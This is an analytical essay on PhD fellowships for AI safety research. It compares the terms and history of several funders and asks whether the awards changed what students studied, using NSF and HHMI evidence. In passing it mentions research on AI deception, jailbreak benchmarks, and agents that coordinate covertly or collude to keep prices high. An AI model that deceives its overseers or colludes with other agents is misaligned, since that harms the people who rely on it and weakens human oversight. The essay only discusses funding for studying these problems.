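Open Philanthropy selected fellows for academic excellence, technical knowledge, careful reasoning, and an interest in making the long-term, large-scale effects of AI a central focus of their research. The last criterion covers far more than safety research, and Open Philanthropy applied it broadly when it chose its first class of seven fellows in 2018. Aditi Raghunathan worked on systems with provable reliability under attack, Ruth Fong on explaining what neural networks represent, and Felix Berkenkamp on robots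 that learn without making dangerous mistakes. The other four studied subjects further from safety. They included Noam Brown, who had built the first AI to beat top players at no-limit poker, and Chris Maddison, who worked on statistical inference and was already a research scientist at DeepMind.

Only one of the seven had not started the PhD. The award may have changed less for the other six, as the interviews with engineering students suggested.

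None of the fellows' 2018 profiles mentions alignment, but in the 2022 class, seven of the eleven people Open Philanthropy profiled wrote of aligning AI with human values, preferences or reasoning. This is partly because the Future of Life Institute, which supports only work on existential risk, had also chosen five of the eleven and paid half their costs. Applicants may also have learned which words funders liked.

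Besides funding, Open Philanthropy planned gatherings once or twice a year where fellows could discuss their work and meet researchers with similar interests. Many academics still dismissed alignment in 2018, but a student who was the only safety researcher in their department could meet peers there who took it seriously. Belonging to a small, selective group that included some very successful young researchers may also have made an interest in AI risk look more respectable to a sceptical advisor.

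There was no 2023 class, and Open Philanthropy seems never to have explained publicly why the program stopped. One possible reason is that it may have seen less need for a yearly competition, since the Future of Life Institute had started a similar fellowship by then and Open Philanthropy had a separate program that could pay for graduate study case by case. A lack of demand is an unlikely explanation, because the number of applicants had more than doubled between 2018 and 2021.

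### The Vitalik Buterin PhD Fellowship

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is a non-profit that campaigns against extreme risks from technology, especially AI. In 2021 it announced a fellowship named after Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. FLI's *Technical PhD Fellowships* describes the terms of the latest round, which closed in November 2025. The fellowship pays tuition and fees for five years, with a possible extension, and provides $10,000 for research costs such as travel and computing. The annual stipend is $40,000 at universities in the United States, Britain and Canada.

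That stipend matches Open Philanthropy's in 2020 and is close to a typical stipend reported by Fortune, so the fellowship's attraction is mainly freedom. FLI also reimburses shortlisted applicants for application fees at up to five PhD programs, or about $400 at roughly $80 each. This helps applicants apply widely in search of a suitable advisor.

FLI restricts topics much more than Open Philanthropy did. It funds "AI existential safety research", which it divides into two kinds. The first is analysis of how AI could cause a catastrophe that permanently and drastically curtails humanity's potential, and of which research could make such a catastrophe less likely. The second is technical research that could help reduce that risk to extremely low levels.

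The conceptual analysis of deception fits FLI's definition better than it fits any conference track. FLI's examples include research on objectives that don't encourage a system to deceive its overseers, and arguments that an existing list of research problems is misguided. An interpretability study qualifies if it helps predict whether a model could behave catastrophically in new situations. A jailbreak benchmark could qualify as a tool for studying a problem that matters to existential risk, but a test of whether chatbots swear would not. FLI excludes work on preventing self-driving car crashes or generally improving AI capabilities, unless it belongs to a coherent plan for reducing existential risk.

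These conditions protect a fellow from an advisor who wants ordinary machine learning research, but they also stop the fellow from switching to research outside existential safety. FLI has checked compliance lightly, through a yearly progress report of about one page.

FLI has also required an advisor to confirm that they will support the student's work on existential safety. This is reasonable, since a student whose advisor disapproves of the topic will struggle even with generous funding. But an advisor has an obvious reason to agree when the student costs them nothing, so the confirmation doesn't show whether they would tolerate two years of theory without a paper, or know enough to spot mistakes in the theory.

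FLI lists 15 fellows: eight in the class of 2022, three in 2023, two in 2024 and two in 2025. Five of them were also Open Philanthropy fellows. Counting those five once, the two programs supported only about 50 people in eight years.

#### A pledge about the first job

Under FLI's current terms, a fellow who takes a job at certain AI companies within two years of finishing the fellowship must give half of their gross pay, including bonuses and stock options, to a charity acceptable to both the fellow and FLI. The rule applies to companies that are racing to build AGI and aren't pushing for strong, binding regulation, and FLI names Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. FLI believes that moving from its fellowship to such a company does more harm than good, even if the person joins a safety team.

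Under the pledge, a fellow who took a job at Anthropic's lowest advertised salary for Alignment Science would give away $175,000 a year, not counting equity, and keep about as much as a new US professor earns. The fellow could still afford to work at a lab but would gain far less money from it.

FLI aims for a research community free from financial conflicts of interest. A student who has pledged to give up half a lab salary has less reason to choose a thesis that pleases labs. The pledge may also increase publication pressure, because the labs' safety teams are among the employers least likely to insist on papers. A fellow who rules them out must rely more on universities, which give papers a lot of weight, or on non-profits and government institutes, which have fewer posts. The pledge changes nothing for a fellow who shares FLI's view of the companies, since they wouldn't have applied to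 a lab anyway.

FLI took no applications for this fellowship in autumn 2026 and says it is pausing to reassess the program's direction. It has given no date for a decision. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Fellowships*, the pause covers all its fellowships, including the *US China AI Governance PhD Fellowship*, which offered doctoral students the same funding for a different subject.

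### OpenAI's year of money

In December 2023, OpenAI's *Superalignment Fast Grants* offered graduate students a shorter, more generous fellowship of $150,000 for one year, half as a stipend and half for computing and research. The fellowship was part of a $10 million program for research on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Applicants didn't need experience in alignment research, and OpenAI promised an answer within four weeks of the deadline.

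OpenAI's computing money was 7.5 times what Open Philanthropy or FLI gave for all research costs. OpenAI also hoped to pay it to the student rather than the university, so that only the student could decide how to spend it. This addressed the advisor's control of computing, a pressure that a stipend does not relieve.

In its answers to applicants' questions, OpenAI asked fellows to send a short email each quarter and to publish "or otherwise make publicly available" their results. A report on a website would have met that condition, so a student whose experiment failed or whose work didn't suit a conference would not have broken OpenAI's terms.

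The fellowship's weakness was that it lasted only 12 months. A student who starts a 12-month project has to finish on time at the first attempt, and afterwards probably goes back to an assistantship. Anyone who expects this would keep working on the advisor's project during the year. The fellowship suited expensive but quick work, such as testing many models, better than a theory that might take three years.

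OpenAI hoped to continue the fellowship if the first year went well. It broke up its Superalignment team in May 2024, and there seems to have been no second round. In September 2026, OpenAI began a five-month program that the listing *Safety Fellowship* describes as a pilot for outside researchers, engineers and practitioners, but the program does not replace PhD funding.

### The Cooperative AI PhD Fellowship

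The Cooperative AI Foundation, a British charity, funds research on problems that arise when several AI systems, or several people and at least one AI system, interact. One example is two trading agents secretly agreeing to keep prices high. Its fellowship has had three rounds, each offering less money than the one before.

In the first round of its PhD fellowship, with a deadline in October 2024, the Cooperative AI Foundation offered up to $40,000 a year for living expenses, plus tuition where a student had to pay it, renewable for the whole PhD. In the second round, a year later, it reserved the $40,000 for a few exceptional candidates and limited all support to three years. The current round, described in *Cooperative AI PhD Fellowship 2027*, pays no stipend or tuition. Fellows get $7,000 a year for conferences and computing, $600 for wellbeing and productivity, and small equipment grants.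 The fellowship lasts one year, and an extension depends on the foundation's budget as well as the student's topic.

Seven thousand dollars would pay for many experiments with commercial models, but it can't replace an assistantship, so a student whose advisor needs image classifiers will still spend most of the week working on them.

Even the earlier stipends gave students less freedom than they seemed to, because they were top-ups. A student who already received $25,000 would get another $15,000. If the $25,000 came from a research assistantship, the student was better paid but still owed the advisor the same work. Only a student who gave up the assistantship, or who had none, could use the money to change topic.

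The Cooperative AI Foundation received 240 applications for the second round of its PhD fellowship, 35% more than for the first, and chose 14 fellows, about 6% of applicants. According to its *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows*, the money for living expenses went to the top 1% of applicants, which would be two or three people. One of the 14 fellows already had a portable National Science Foundation fellowship, and a small research budget is probably most useful to someone in that position.

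The foundation funds a narrow subject. It generally doesn't pay for work on aligning one AI system with one person, so a study of how several models might deceive people together would qualify, but a study of a single deceptive model would not. One of the 2026 fellows is studying the mechanisms inside models that let agents coordinate covertly. Students have plenty of freedom within the subject. In the second round, the foundation promised to renew support even if the research no longer matched the original proposal, as long as it was still about cooperative AI.

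### Money for students starting in 2026 or 2027

Someone applying in December 2026 to start a PhD the following autumn has fewer fellowships to choose from than an applicant in 2021 had. The Open Phil AI Fellowship has ended and the Buterin fellowship is paused. The Cooperative AI Foundation's 2027 Cooperative AI PhD Fellowship is accepting applications until December 20, but it does not cover living expenses.

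Of these funders, only Coefficient Giving still offers new PhD students money for living costs. The money comes from a general program for people who want careers that reduce global catastrophic risks or otherwise improve the long-term future. The program has no deadline, no fixed number of awards and no standard stipend. Applicants from any country send a proposal and a personal statement of up to 250 words each, a rough budget, a CV and a transcript. Coefficient Giving aims to reply within six weeks. In May 2026 it began a temporary arrangement to assess applications jointly with BlueDot Impact, which runs AI safety courses.

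One of the program's sample applicants is a final-year undergraduate who wants a machine learning PhD in order to work on AI risk. But the program also pays for master's degrees, internships and a few months of private study, and most of its grants are for less than a year. The only doctoral student among the four recipients it features studies law and AI at Cambridge. The number of machine learning PhDs it supports is not public.

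Because Coefficient Giving wants its money to make a difference, it may turn down a good applicant who has equivalent support. A student with a three-year portable fellowship would probably get nothing for those years. A student whose only offer is an assistantship on a defense contract has a strong case. Recipients must report any other income and changes in their enrollment, and the funder may then adjust the grant. This policy directs money to the students whose other funding options restrict them most, but a student who wins a second award may gain little from it.

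Coefficient Giving would also consider paying for a machine learning professor to spend a one-year sabbatical exploring safety. The professor could later supervise student projects on safety that they would previously have turned down.

Two other options lie partly outside safety. *University of Oxford Technical AI Governance DPhil Studentships 2027* (Rotich, 2026) announces doctoral places at Oxford for work that combines AI, engineering and public policy, starting in October 2027. A student who wins one can't take it to another university. Google's fellowship covers 11 research areas in computer science. *Google backs 148 PhD fellows with $13 million for AI research* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the 2026 class has 148 students in 38 countries, who also get computing resources and a mentor from Google. That is nearly three times as many people in one year as Open Philanthropy and FLI supported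 in eight. A student working on robustness or interpretability could reasonably apply, but caring about AI risk would give them no advantage over other applicants in those areas.

### The terms side by side

| | Open Phil AI Fellowship, ended | Buterin fellowship, paused | OpenAI Superalignment Fellowship, one round | Cooperative AI, 2027 round | Coefficient Giving, open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
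| Length | To the end of the fifth year; up to five years in the last call | Five years, extension possible | One year | One year, extendable | Varies |
| Stipend per year | $40,000 | $40,000 in the US, UK and Canada | $75,000 | None | Applicant proposes a budget |
| Tuition | Yes | Yes | Not mentioned | No | Possible |
| Research and computing, per year | $10,000 | $10,000 | $75,000 | $7,000 | Not specified |
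| Topic | Anything in AI | AI existential safety | Safety of superhuman AI | Cooperative AI | Must serve a career reducing catastrophic risk or improving the long-term future |
| Publications | No stated rule; academic excellence counted | No stated rule | No alignment experience needed | No stated rule; academic excellence counted in the 2026 round | No stated rule; CV and transcript |
| Advisor's part | Applicants needed recommendation letters | Must confirm support for the topic | Not mentioned | Not mentioned; two reference letters in the 2026 round | Not mentioned |
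| Renewal and reporting | Renewal possible in the last call | Short yearly report | Quarterly email, public results | Must stay on topic; depends on budget | Must report other income |
| Community | Gatherings once or twice a year | Online and in-person events | Online group, planned office hours | Events, with travel paid | Not mentioned |

Of a fellowship's features, a multi-year stipend does the most to prevent topic lock-in, because an advisor can't threaten the student's pay. A computing budget matters for experiments but hardly at all for conceptual work. Events help students who have no colleagues in safety, and could introduce them to a second referee who understands their work, which would make them less dependent on the advisor's letter. A broad choice of topics protects students from the funder's mistakes about which research matters.

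The two longest programs, Open Philanthropy's and FLI's, combined most of these features, but neither takes applications today. A student who starts in 2027 can try to get something similar by combining Coefficient Giving's funding with the Cooperative AI Foundation's budget and events, but only if the thesis is about multi-agent systems.

### Competing for the money

None of these funders openly requires publications, but if papers help applicants win, students still face pressure to publish before they apply. Academic excellence was first on Open Philanthropy's list of criteria, and two of its seven fellows in 2018 had already won a best paper award at NeurIPS. A student with that record could probably take on a risky project without a fellowship. A student who had spent two years on a theory of deception and had no papers needed the freedom more but would have looked like a weaker applicant.

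The competition also affects applicants who are rejected. In 2021 Open Philanthropy initially chose five fellows, who together could receive up to 25 years of support, or about 23 days for each of the 397 applicants. If the typical applicant spent more than 23 extra days on low-risk, publishable work to improve their chances, the fellowship would have reduced the total time students had free from publication pressure. The actual loss was probably much smaller, because the odds were about one in 80, so few people would have rearranged their research for the fellowship alone, and employers were already rewarding the same papers.

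Choosing fellows before the PhD, as FLI often did, gives them the most time to benefit. But it also means that students compete for fellowships during their undergraduate or master's years, when publishing a paper depends heavily on whether their university has a professor willing to involve beginners in research.

Proposal requirements can also favor low-risk projects. OpenAI advised applicants to be concrete and to describe crisply what they planned to do. FLI has asked for a technical specification of the proposed research, and the Cooperative AI Foundation asks for a two-page proposal. A student can describe a jailbreak benchmark precisely before building it, but much of the work in the deception analysis is deciding what question to ask, so an honest proposal for it would sound vague. A reviewer who marks it down for vagueness penalizes the kind of project the fellowship was supposed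 to make possible.

Some funders also judge their fellows by papers afterwards. FLI's page lists 15 papers under the heading of results, 11 of them with the name of a conference or workshop. The published terms don't make renewal depend on such papers, but a fellow who reads the list could easily conclude that FLI wants more of them.

A funder could give promising people several years of unconditional funding. The risk is that beginners with no one to tell them when an idea is wrong may spend the time on something useless. A PhD program provides an advisor, though students who bring their own funding may see less of their advisor than other students do.

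Coefficient Giving's application requires a CV, a transcript and two 250-word statements, but no letters of recommendation. Coefficient Giving accepts that a candidate's plans may be uncertain or even unlikely to work out, provided the candidate has thought about them critically and in reasonable detail. That should suit a student with a risky idea and no papers. But AI can now write convincing statements in seconds, so the CV and transcript are the hardest parts to fake. Coefficient Giving sometimes adds a short interview, where a student with no papers could show how well they understand the problem.

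## Whether the funding changed what students worked on

A funder judging what the fellowships from Open Philanthropy and the Future of Life Institute (FLI) achieved would want to know whether the fellows worked on safety, whether they did more of it than they would have without the fellowship, and whether they took on longer or riskier projects.

Reading the fellows' papers would show whether they worked on safety, but not whether the fellowship was the reason. Open Philanthropy's 2020 class had ten fellows and cost about $2.3 million. Suppose, hypothetically, eight of them did safety research, and six of those eight would have done it anyway, on an assistantship or another award. The fellowship would then have changed what two people worked on. The cost would be about $287,500 for each fellow who worked on safety, but about $1.15 million for each fellow who did so because of the award.

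| Fellows of the eight who would have worked on safety anyway | Fellows whose topic changed | Cost per changed fellow |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | $383,000 |
| 4 | 4 | $575,000 |
| 6 | 2 | $1.15 million |
| 7 | 1 | $2.3 million |

For every row, the funder's website would show the same eight safety researchers. The calculation also counts only changes of topic. A fellow who would have studied deception anyway might study it full-time instead of one day a week, which could be worth as much as recruiting someone new.

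### What the fellows studied when they won

A fellowship can change more students' plans if fewer of them were already heading for safety. Catherine Olsson, who worked on Open Philanthropy's technical AI program and helped investigate the 2020 grants, said in an online discussion that the fellows were "mostly not" early-career AI safety researchers. She was replying to another participant who had called them that, and who then answered that the case for funding them must be quite different.

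As a rough check, the table groups the 30 profiles of award recipients that Open Philanthropy published from 2018 to 2021 by the recipients' stated research aims. "Safe behavior or human values" covers anyone who wanted AI to act safely, align with people's values or learn what people want. "Robustness, reliability or interpretability" covers those who named one of these aims but none from the first category.

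| Class | Profiles | Safe behavior or human values | Robustness, reliability or interpretability | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 7 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 2019 | 8 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 2020 | 10 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 2021 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 30 | 7 | 10 | 13 |

Olsson was right if safety means only the narrower set of aims, which 7 of the 30 fellows stated. If it also includes robustness, reliability and interpretability, the total rises to 17, a small majority. The 2022 fellows mentioned alignment much more often, so their fellowship probably had less room to change people's topics than the earlier one.

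Each profile is only a few sentences long, and another reader might sort several of them differently. In 2020, for example, Ethan Perez wanted to develop learning methods that could answer questions people can't. His profile counts as "other" here because it doesn't mention safety, but that goal is close to research on scalable oversight. The profiles are also a poor record of what fellows did before applying, and their earlier papers would be better evidence, because applicants knew what Open Philanthropy cared about and may have described their work to match.

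Only three of the 30 students had not yet started their PhDs, so most already had an advisor, and many had a research project, when they received the award.

### Three fellows' later careers

Open Philanthropy's award pages describe the fellows at the time they won, so these pages can't show how many of the 30 went on to work on safety. Other public pages show what a few of them did later.

Aditi Raghunathan, the 2018 fellow who studied provable reliability, has kept working on much the same question, though the systems she studies have changed. She was a second-year student at Stanford at the time. According to ICLR's *Aditi Raghunathan*, she finished her PhD in 2021, went to Berkeley as a postdoc and then became an assistant professor at Carnegie Mellon, still working on robustness. TWIML's podcast guest profile, *Aditi Raghunathan*, describes her as interested in finding the root causes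 of failures in frontier models and making the models more reliable and safe.

It is hard to credit the fellowship with that direction, because Raghunathan was already working on robustness when she won it. She might also have had similar freedom without Open Philanthropy, since Schmidt Sciences' *Aditi Raghunathan* lists a Google PhD fellowship among her honors. Open Philanthropy later helped fund her research group at Carnegie Mellon. If its money did keep her on the subject, that grant may have mattered more than the fellowship.

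Dan Hendrycks, from the 2020 class, was a second-year student at Berkeley who already wanted to work out what safe AI would require. He studied how models perform in unfamiliar conditions and was building tests of how well they reflect human values. He clearly worked on safety later in his career, as described earlier, but he had started before the award.

Adam Gleave, who later founded the safety non-profit FAR.AI, won his award in 2022 as a fifth-year student. Open Philanthropy reported that he had already developed a way to measure the difference between two reward functions, and had shown that an opponent behaving almost at random could make a trained AI player fail. An award that late in the PhD could do little to change his thesis topic, but it might have given him time to finish, or made it easier to start an organization instead of taking a job.

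These three are easy to trace because they became prominent, so they are not a fair sample. A fellow who left research, or who moved from safety to making models more capable, would be harder to find, but their career would be just as informative to a funder.

### Why fellows would differ anyway

All three illustrate a selection effect. Open Philanthropy chose people partly for their interest in AI's long-term effects, and such people are more likely than other students to work on safety, whoever funds them.

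The problem is worse for a program that selects specifically for safety. In *Erik Jenner*, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) describes a 2022 fellow who had worked on reward learning at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI before starting a PhD there under Stuart Russell, on aligning powerful AI with human values. Both FLI and Open Philanthropy funded him. With that history and that advisor, he would very probably have worked on safety even if he had been funded as a research assistant instead. FLI pays only for safety research, so it can expect nearly all its fellows to do it, and a high share would be almost no evidence of FLI's influence.

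Comparing fellows' topics before and after the award doesn't show how much the fellowship changed them either, because safety research was growing throughout the field. Suppose four of ten fellows moved into safety during their PhDs, and three of ten similar students without the fellowship did the same. Anyone relying on the before-and-after comparison would attribute four moves to the fellowship when it caused one.

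Open Philanthropy also funded students who were more clearly committed to safety. It says that in 2018 it gave two AI researchers about $159,000 in scholarships, as part of an effort to support "value-aligned and qualified early-career researchers" in technical safety. That is about $80,000 each over two years, compared with $230,000 over five years for each 2020 fellow. The scholarships look cheaper per safety researcher, but a scholarship is least likely to change the topic of people chosen for their commitment to safety.

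### What the funders have reported

No controlled study of a safety PhD fellowship appears to exist. Neither Open Philanthropy nor FLI seems to have published an evaluation that compares its fellows with similar applicants it turned down.

Open Philanthropy did review an earlier grant, which paid for safety projects that FLI had chosen through an open competition. A year and a half into the projects, Open Philanthropy called the results "somewhat difficult to assess", because the grant's main purpose was to help the field grow. Daniel Dewey, who had helped FLI run the competition, then became Open Philanthropy's program officer for AI risk and investigated the fellowship grants. Staff like Dewey know a program far better than an outsider could, but an outside evaluator would have less at stake in the findings.

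A funder can measure what its fellows worked on and compare that with the work of applicants it nearly funded. But a fellowship meant to build a field could also succeed by making safety respectable in a department, and counting fellows' papers would not measure that.

Asking safety researchers what drew them into the field is cheaper, but such surveys reach only people who entered it. Even if half of them credited a grant, we wouldn't know how many grant winners had left the field, or how many respondents would have entered it without a grant. People also tend to remember the events that fit the career they ended up with. A fellow who says "the fellowship let me work on alignment" may be right, or may have forgotten that their advisor would have allowed it anyway. First-hand accounts are most useful when they are specific, such as a student naming the project that another grant required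 and the one the fellowship paid for instead.

### What happened to NSF fellows

The best comparison of winners with runners-up comes from the US National Science Foundation's (NSF) portable graduate fellowship. For their 2014 *Evaluation of the National Science Foundation's Graduate Research Fellowship Program*, Bartolone, Halverson and colleagues surveyed 7,014 people who won the fellowship between 1994 and 2011 and 3,199 who received an honorable mention. About 78% of the people they contacted replied.

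Reviewers put the best applicants in a top group and recommend another group for funding if there is enough money. Some people in the recommended group win, and the others receive an honorable mention. The evaluators compared only these two sets of people, leaving out the top group. They then weighted people by how likely they were to win given their backgrounds, so that the winners and the honorable mentions would have similar backgrounds.

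| Outcome during graduate school | Effect size | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Opportunity to choose research projects | 0.10 | Yes |
| Ease of changing advisor | 0.02 | No |
| Ease of changing department | −0.05 | No |
| Changing field of study | −0.06 | No |
| Training in research, teaching, industry and policy | −0.10 | Yes |
| Papers presented at international meetings | 0.13 | Yes |
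| Journal articles | 0.06 | No |

Fellows felt slightly freer to choose their projects than runners-up did, by a tenth of a standard deviation. If the answers follow a bell curve, the average fellow reported more freedom than about 54% of runners-up; with no effect, the figure would be 50%. Fellows were no more likely to change field, but that measure would miss a student who moved from image classifiers to deception in AI models without leaving computer science. In one of the evaluators' alternative models, fellows thought it somewhat easier to change advisor.

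The same survey gives a little evidence that fellows didn't generally use their freedom to attempt work that delayed the degree. Fellows were more likely than runners-up to finish a PhD within ten years, and those who finished took no longer than the runners-up who finished. Fellows may still have chosen slower projects, since a student could replace four short projects with one long one and graduate on time.

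Fellows also reported less training, and professors told the evaluators that fellows missed the larger and more complex projects that research assistants join. University administrators said that the fellowships freed money for other students. A safety fellowship may therefore also add one ordinary machine learning researcher for each student it supports, which complicates any estimate of the cost per student whose work changes.

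The study by Graddy-Reed and colleagues, described earlier, covers many of the same cohorts but uses publication records instead of a survey. Winning the fellowship added about 4.5 citations per paper, against an average of 32. It also added 0.72 publications when the researchers counted conference papers, books and chapters, which matters for computer scientists because they publish mostly at conferences. These gains could mean that fellows chose better problems, that they had more time because they didn't teach, or that the award's prestige attracted readers.

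For the most productive tenth of students, the award had no clear effect on how many papers they published. Safety funders have picked perhaps 4% of applicants or fewer, so their fellows may resemble that top tenth more than they resemble the average NSF fellow. But the researchers identified the top tenth by all their publications, including papers written after the award. The fellowship itself could therefore have put some students in the top tenth by making them more productive, which makes the comparison hard to interpret.

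Graddy-Reed and colleagues also asked fellows, runners-up and advisors about their experience. Of those who replied, 63% described benefits, 31% were neutral and 7% described drawbacks. One advisor said that a student's award had let the advisor's own research branch out. Researchers would miss this effect if they studied only students. A fellow whose department hadn't supported the proposal complained of "no peer support or networking among the awardees". Open Philanthropy's gatherings were meant to provide that support.

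The NSF results apply in part to safety fellowships, because the students are at the same stage, the money replaces the same assistantships, and the same advisors and employers judge the work. But NSF doesn't choose people for their interest in a particular danger or introduce them to others who share it. Its results can show what happens when students get more freedom, but not whether a funder can get them to work on a particular subject. FLI's fellowship could have a larger effect on topics, because a student who wants the money has to work on existential safety.

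### Long funding for established biologists

There is stronger evidence that long-term funding that tolerates failure makes scientists more adventurous, but it is about professors. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) studied biomedical scientists appointed by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a large American charity. HHMI funds scientists rather than particular projects, for five years at a time, and usually renews them at least once. It tolerates early failure and lets them change direction. Standard grants from the US National Institutes of Health are shorter, pay for a planned project, and are hard to renew if the project fails.

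The economists compared 73 HHMI scientists with several hundred others who had won prestigious prizes early in their careers. They weighted the prize winners to resemble the HHMI scientists, then compared how each group's work changed over time. HHMI scientists published 39% more papers than expected and 96% more papers that ranked among the most cited 1%. They also published 35% more papers that did worse than any of their earlier ones. One would expect people taking bigger risks to have both more hits and more failures. The HHMI scientists also moved further from the subjects of their previous work.

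HHMI may have seen promise in the scientists it appointed that the prize winners lacked and that publication records didn't show. The appointment also brings prestige and a lot of money, so the study can't isolate the effect of tolerating failure.

Two features of HHMI's funding could carry over to a PhD fellowship. One is its length, since a student funded for five years can spend one of them on an idea that doesn't work and still have time for other work. The other is the freedom to drop a project without asking the funder. Open Philanthropy gave its fellows this freedom, and FLI gives it within existential safety.

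The main difference is who judges researchers when their funding ends. HHMI promised to be patient with early failure and decides on renewal itself, but a PhD student has to satisfy employers who made no such promise. A student who spends three years on a theory of deception that doesn't work may keep the fellowship but have no papers to show a hiring committee. HHMI's scientists had also already run successful laboratories, while a beginner may not know when to give up on an idea. For a safety fellowship to work in the same way, the funder might also have to offer funding for a first postdoc and judge applicants on the quality of their failed attempts.

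### Comparing applicants on either side of the cut-off

A funder could measure its effect by comparing applicants it narrowly accepted with those it narrowly rejected. If reviewers score applicants from 0 to 100 and the funder accepts those above 85, a student with 86 probably resembles a student with 84, and small differences between reviewers could have reversed their places. A large gap in what the two groups later study would be good evidence that the fellowship caused it.

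The funder would need to keep the scores and collect each applicant's papers from before the decision. Four or five years later, people who didn't know who had won would read the new papers, with names and acknowledgments removed, and record whether each was about safety. They should use both a narrow and a broad definition of safety, because the choice made a large difference to the count of Open Philanthropy's fellows. To see whether winners took more risks, the funder could ask winners and unsuccessful applicants how long each project lasted and how many they had abandoned. It could also compare the spread of the two groups' citations as well as the average.

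At present, only safety funders can study their runners-up, because they generally don't publish the names. NSF publishes the names of its runners-up every year, which allowed Graddy-Reed and colleagues to study them. Safety funders could ask applicants for permission to share their records with a researcher.

Comparing winners with rejected applicants would miss any change common to both groups. One NSF runner-up said that applying had helped to clarify their research interests. If applying to a safety funder made some people in both groups think harder about AI risk, the difference between the groups would understate the program's effect. Some rejected applicants would also win other fellowships. The comparison would then measure what this fellowship added to the money already available, which is what its funder needs to know, but not the effect of not depending on an advisor's grant.

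The bigger obstacle is the number of people. Suppose that 60% of the students just below the cut-off go on to work on safety, and that the fellowship raises the share to 80%. The number needed on each side for an 80% chance of detecting that difference is roughly

*n* = 7.84 × [0.6 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.2] / 0.2² ≈ 78,

where 7.84 comes from the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. Open Philanthropy's five classes had about 40 fellows altogether, and only some of them can have been close to the cut-off. With 20 people on each side, a measured gain of 20 percentage points would have a margin of error of about 28 points either way. The true effect could be a gain of 48 points or a loss of 8.

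Including people further from the cut-off would enlarge the sample but make winners and losers less alike. Pooling Open Philanthropy's and FLI's fellows would give only about 50 winners, and the two fellowships have different terms. A funder could instead accept the highest-scoring applicants and choose at random among the next group, which would make the lottery's winners and losers comparable even if the scores were unreliable. But a program that awarded five places a year by lottery would need about 16 years to reach 78 winners.

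It would help more if the readers recorded the share of each student's research devoted to safety, rather than just whether the student worked on it, and adjusted for the share before the award. If the correlation between the shares before and after the award is *r*, the adjustment multiplies the number of people needed by about 1 − *r*², so a correlation of 0.7 would roughly halve it. Even then, reaching that number with five places a year would take about eight years, and the kind of safety research worth funding might have changed by then. Google's fellowship, which had 148 winners in 2026 alone, could supply enough people much sooner. But Google doesn't select for concern about AI risk, so the result would apply mainly to students who hadn't been planning to work on safety.
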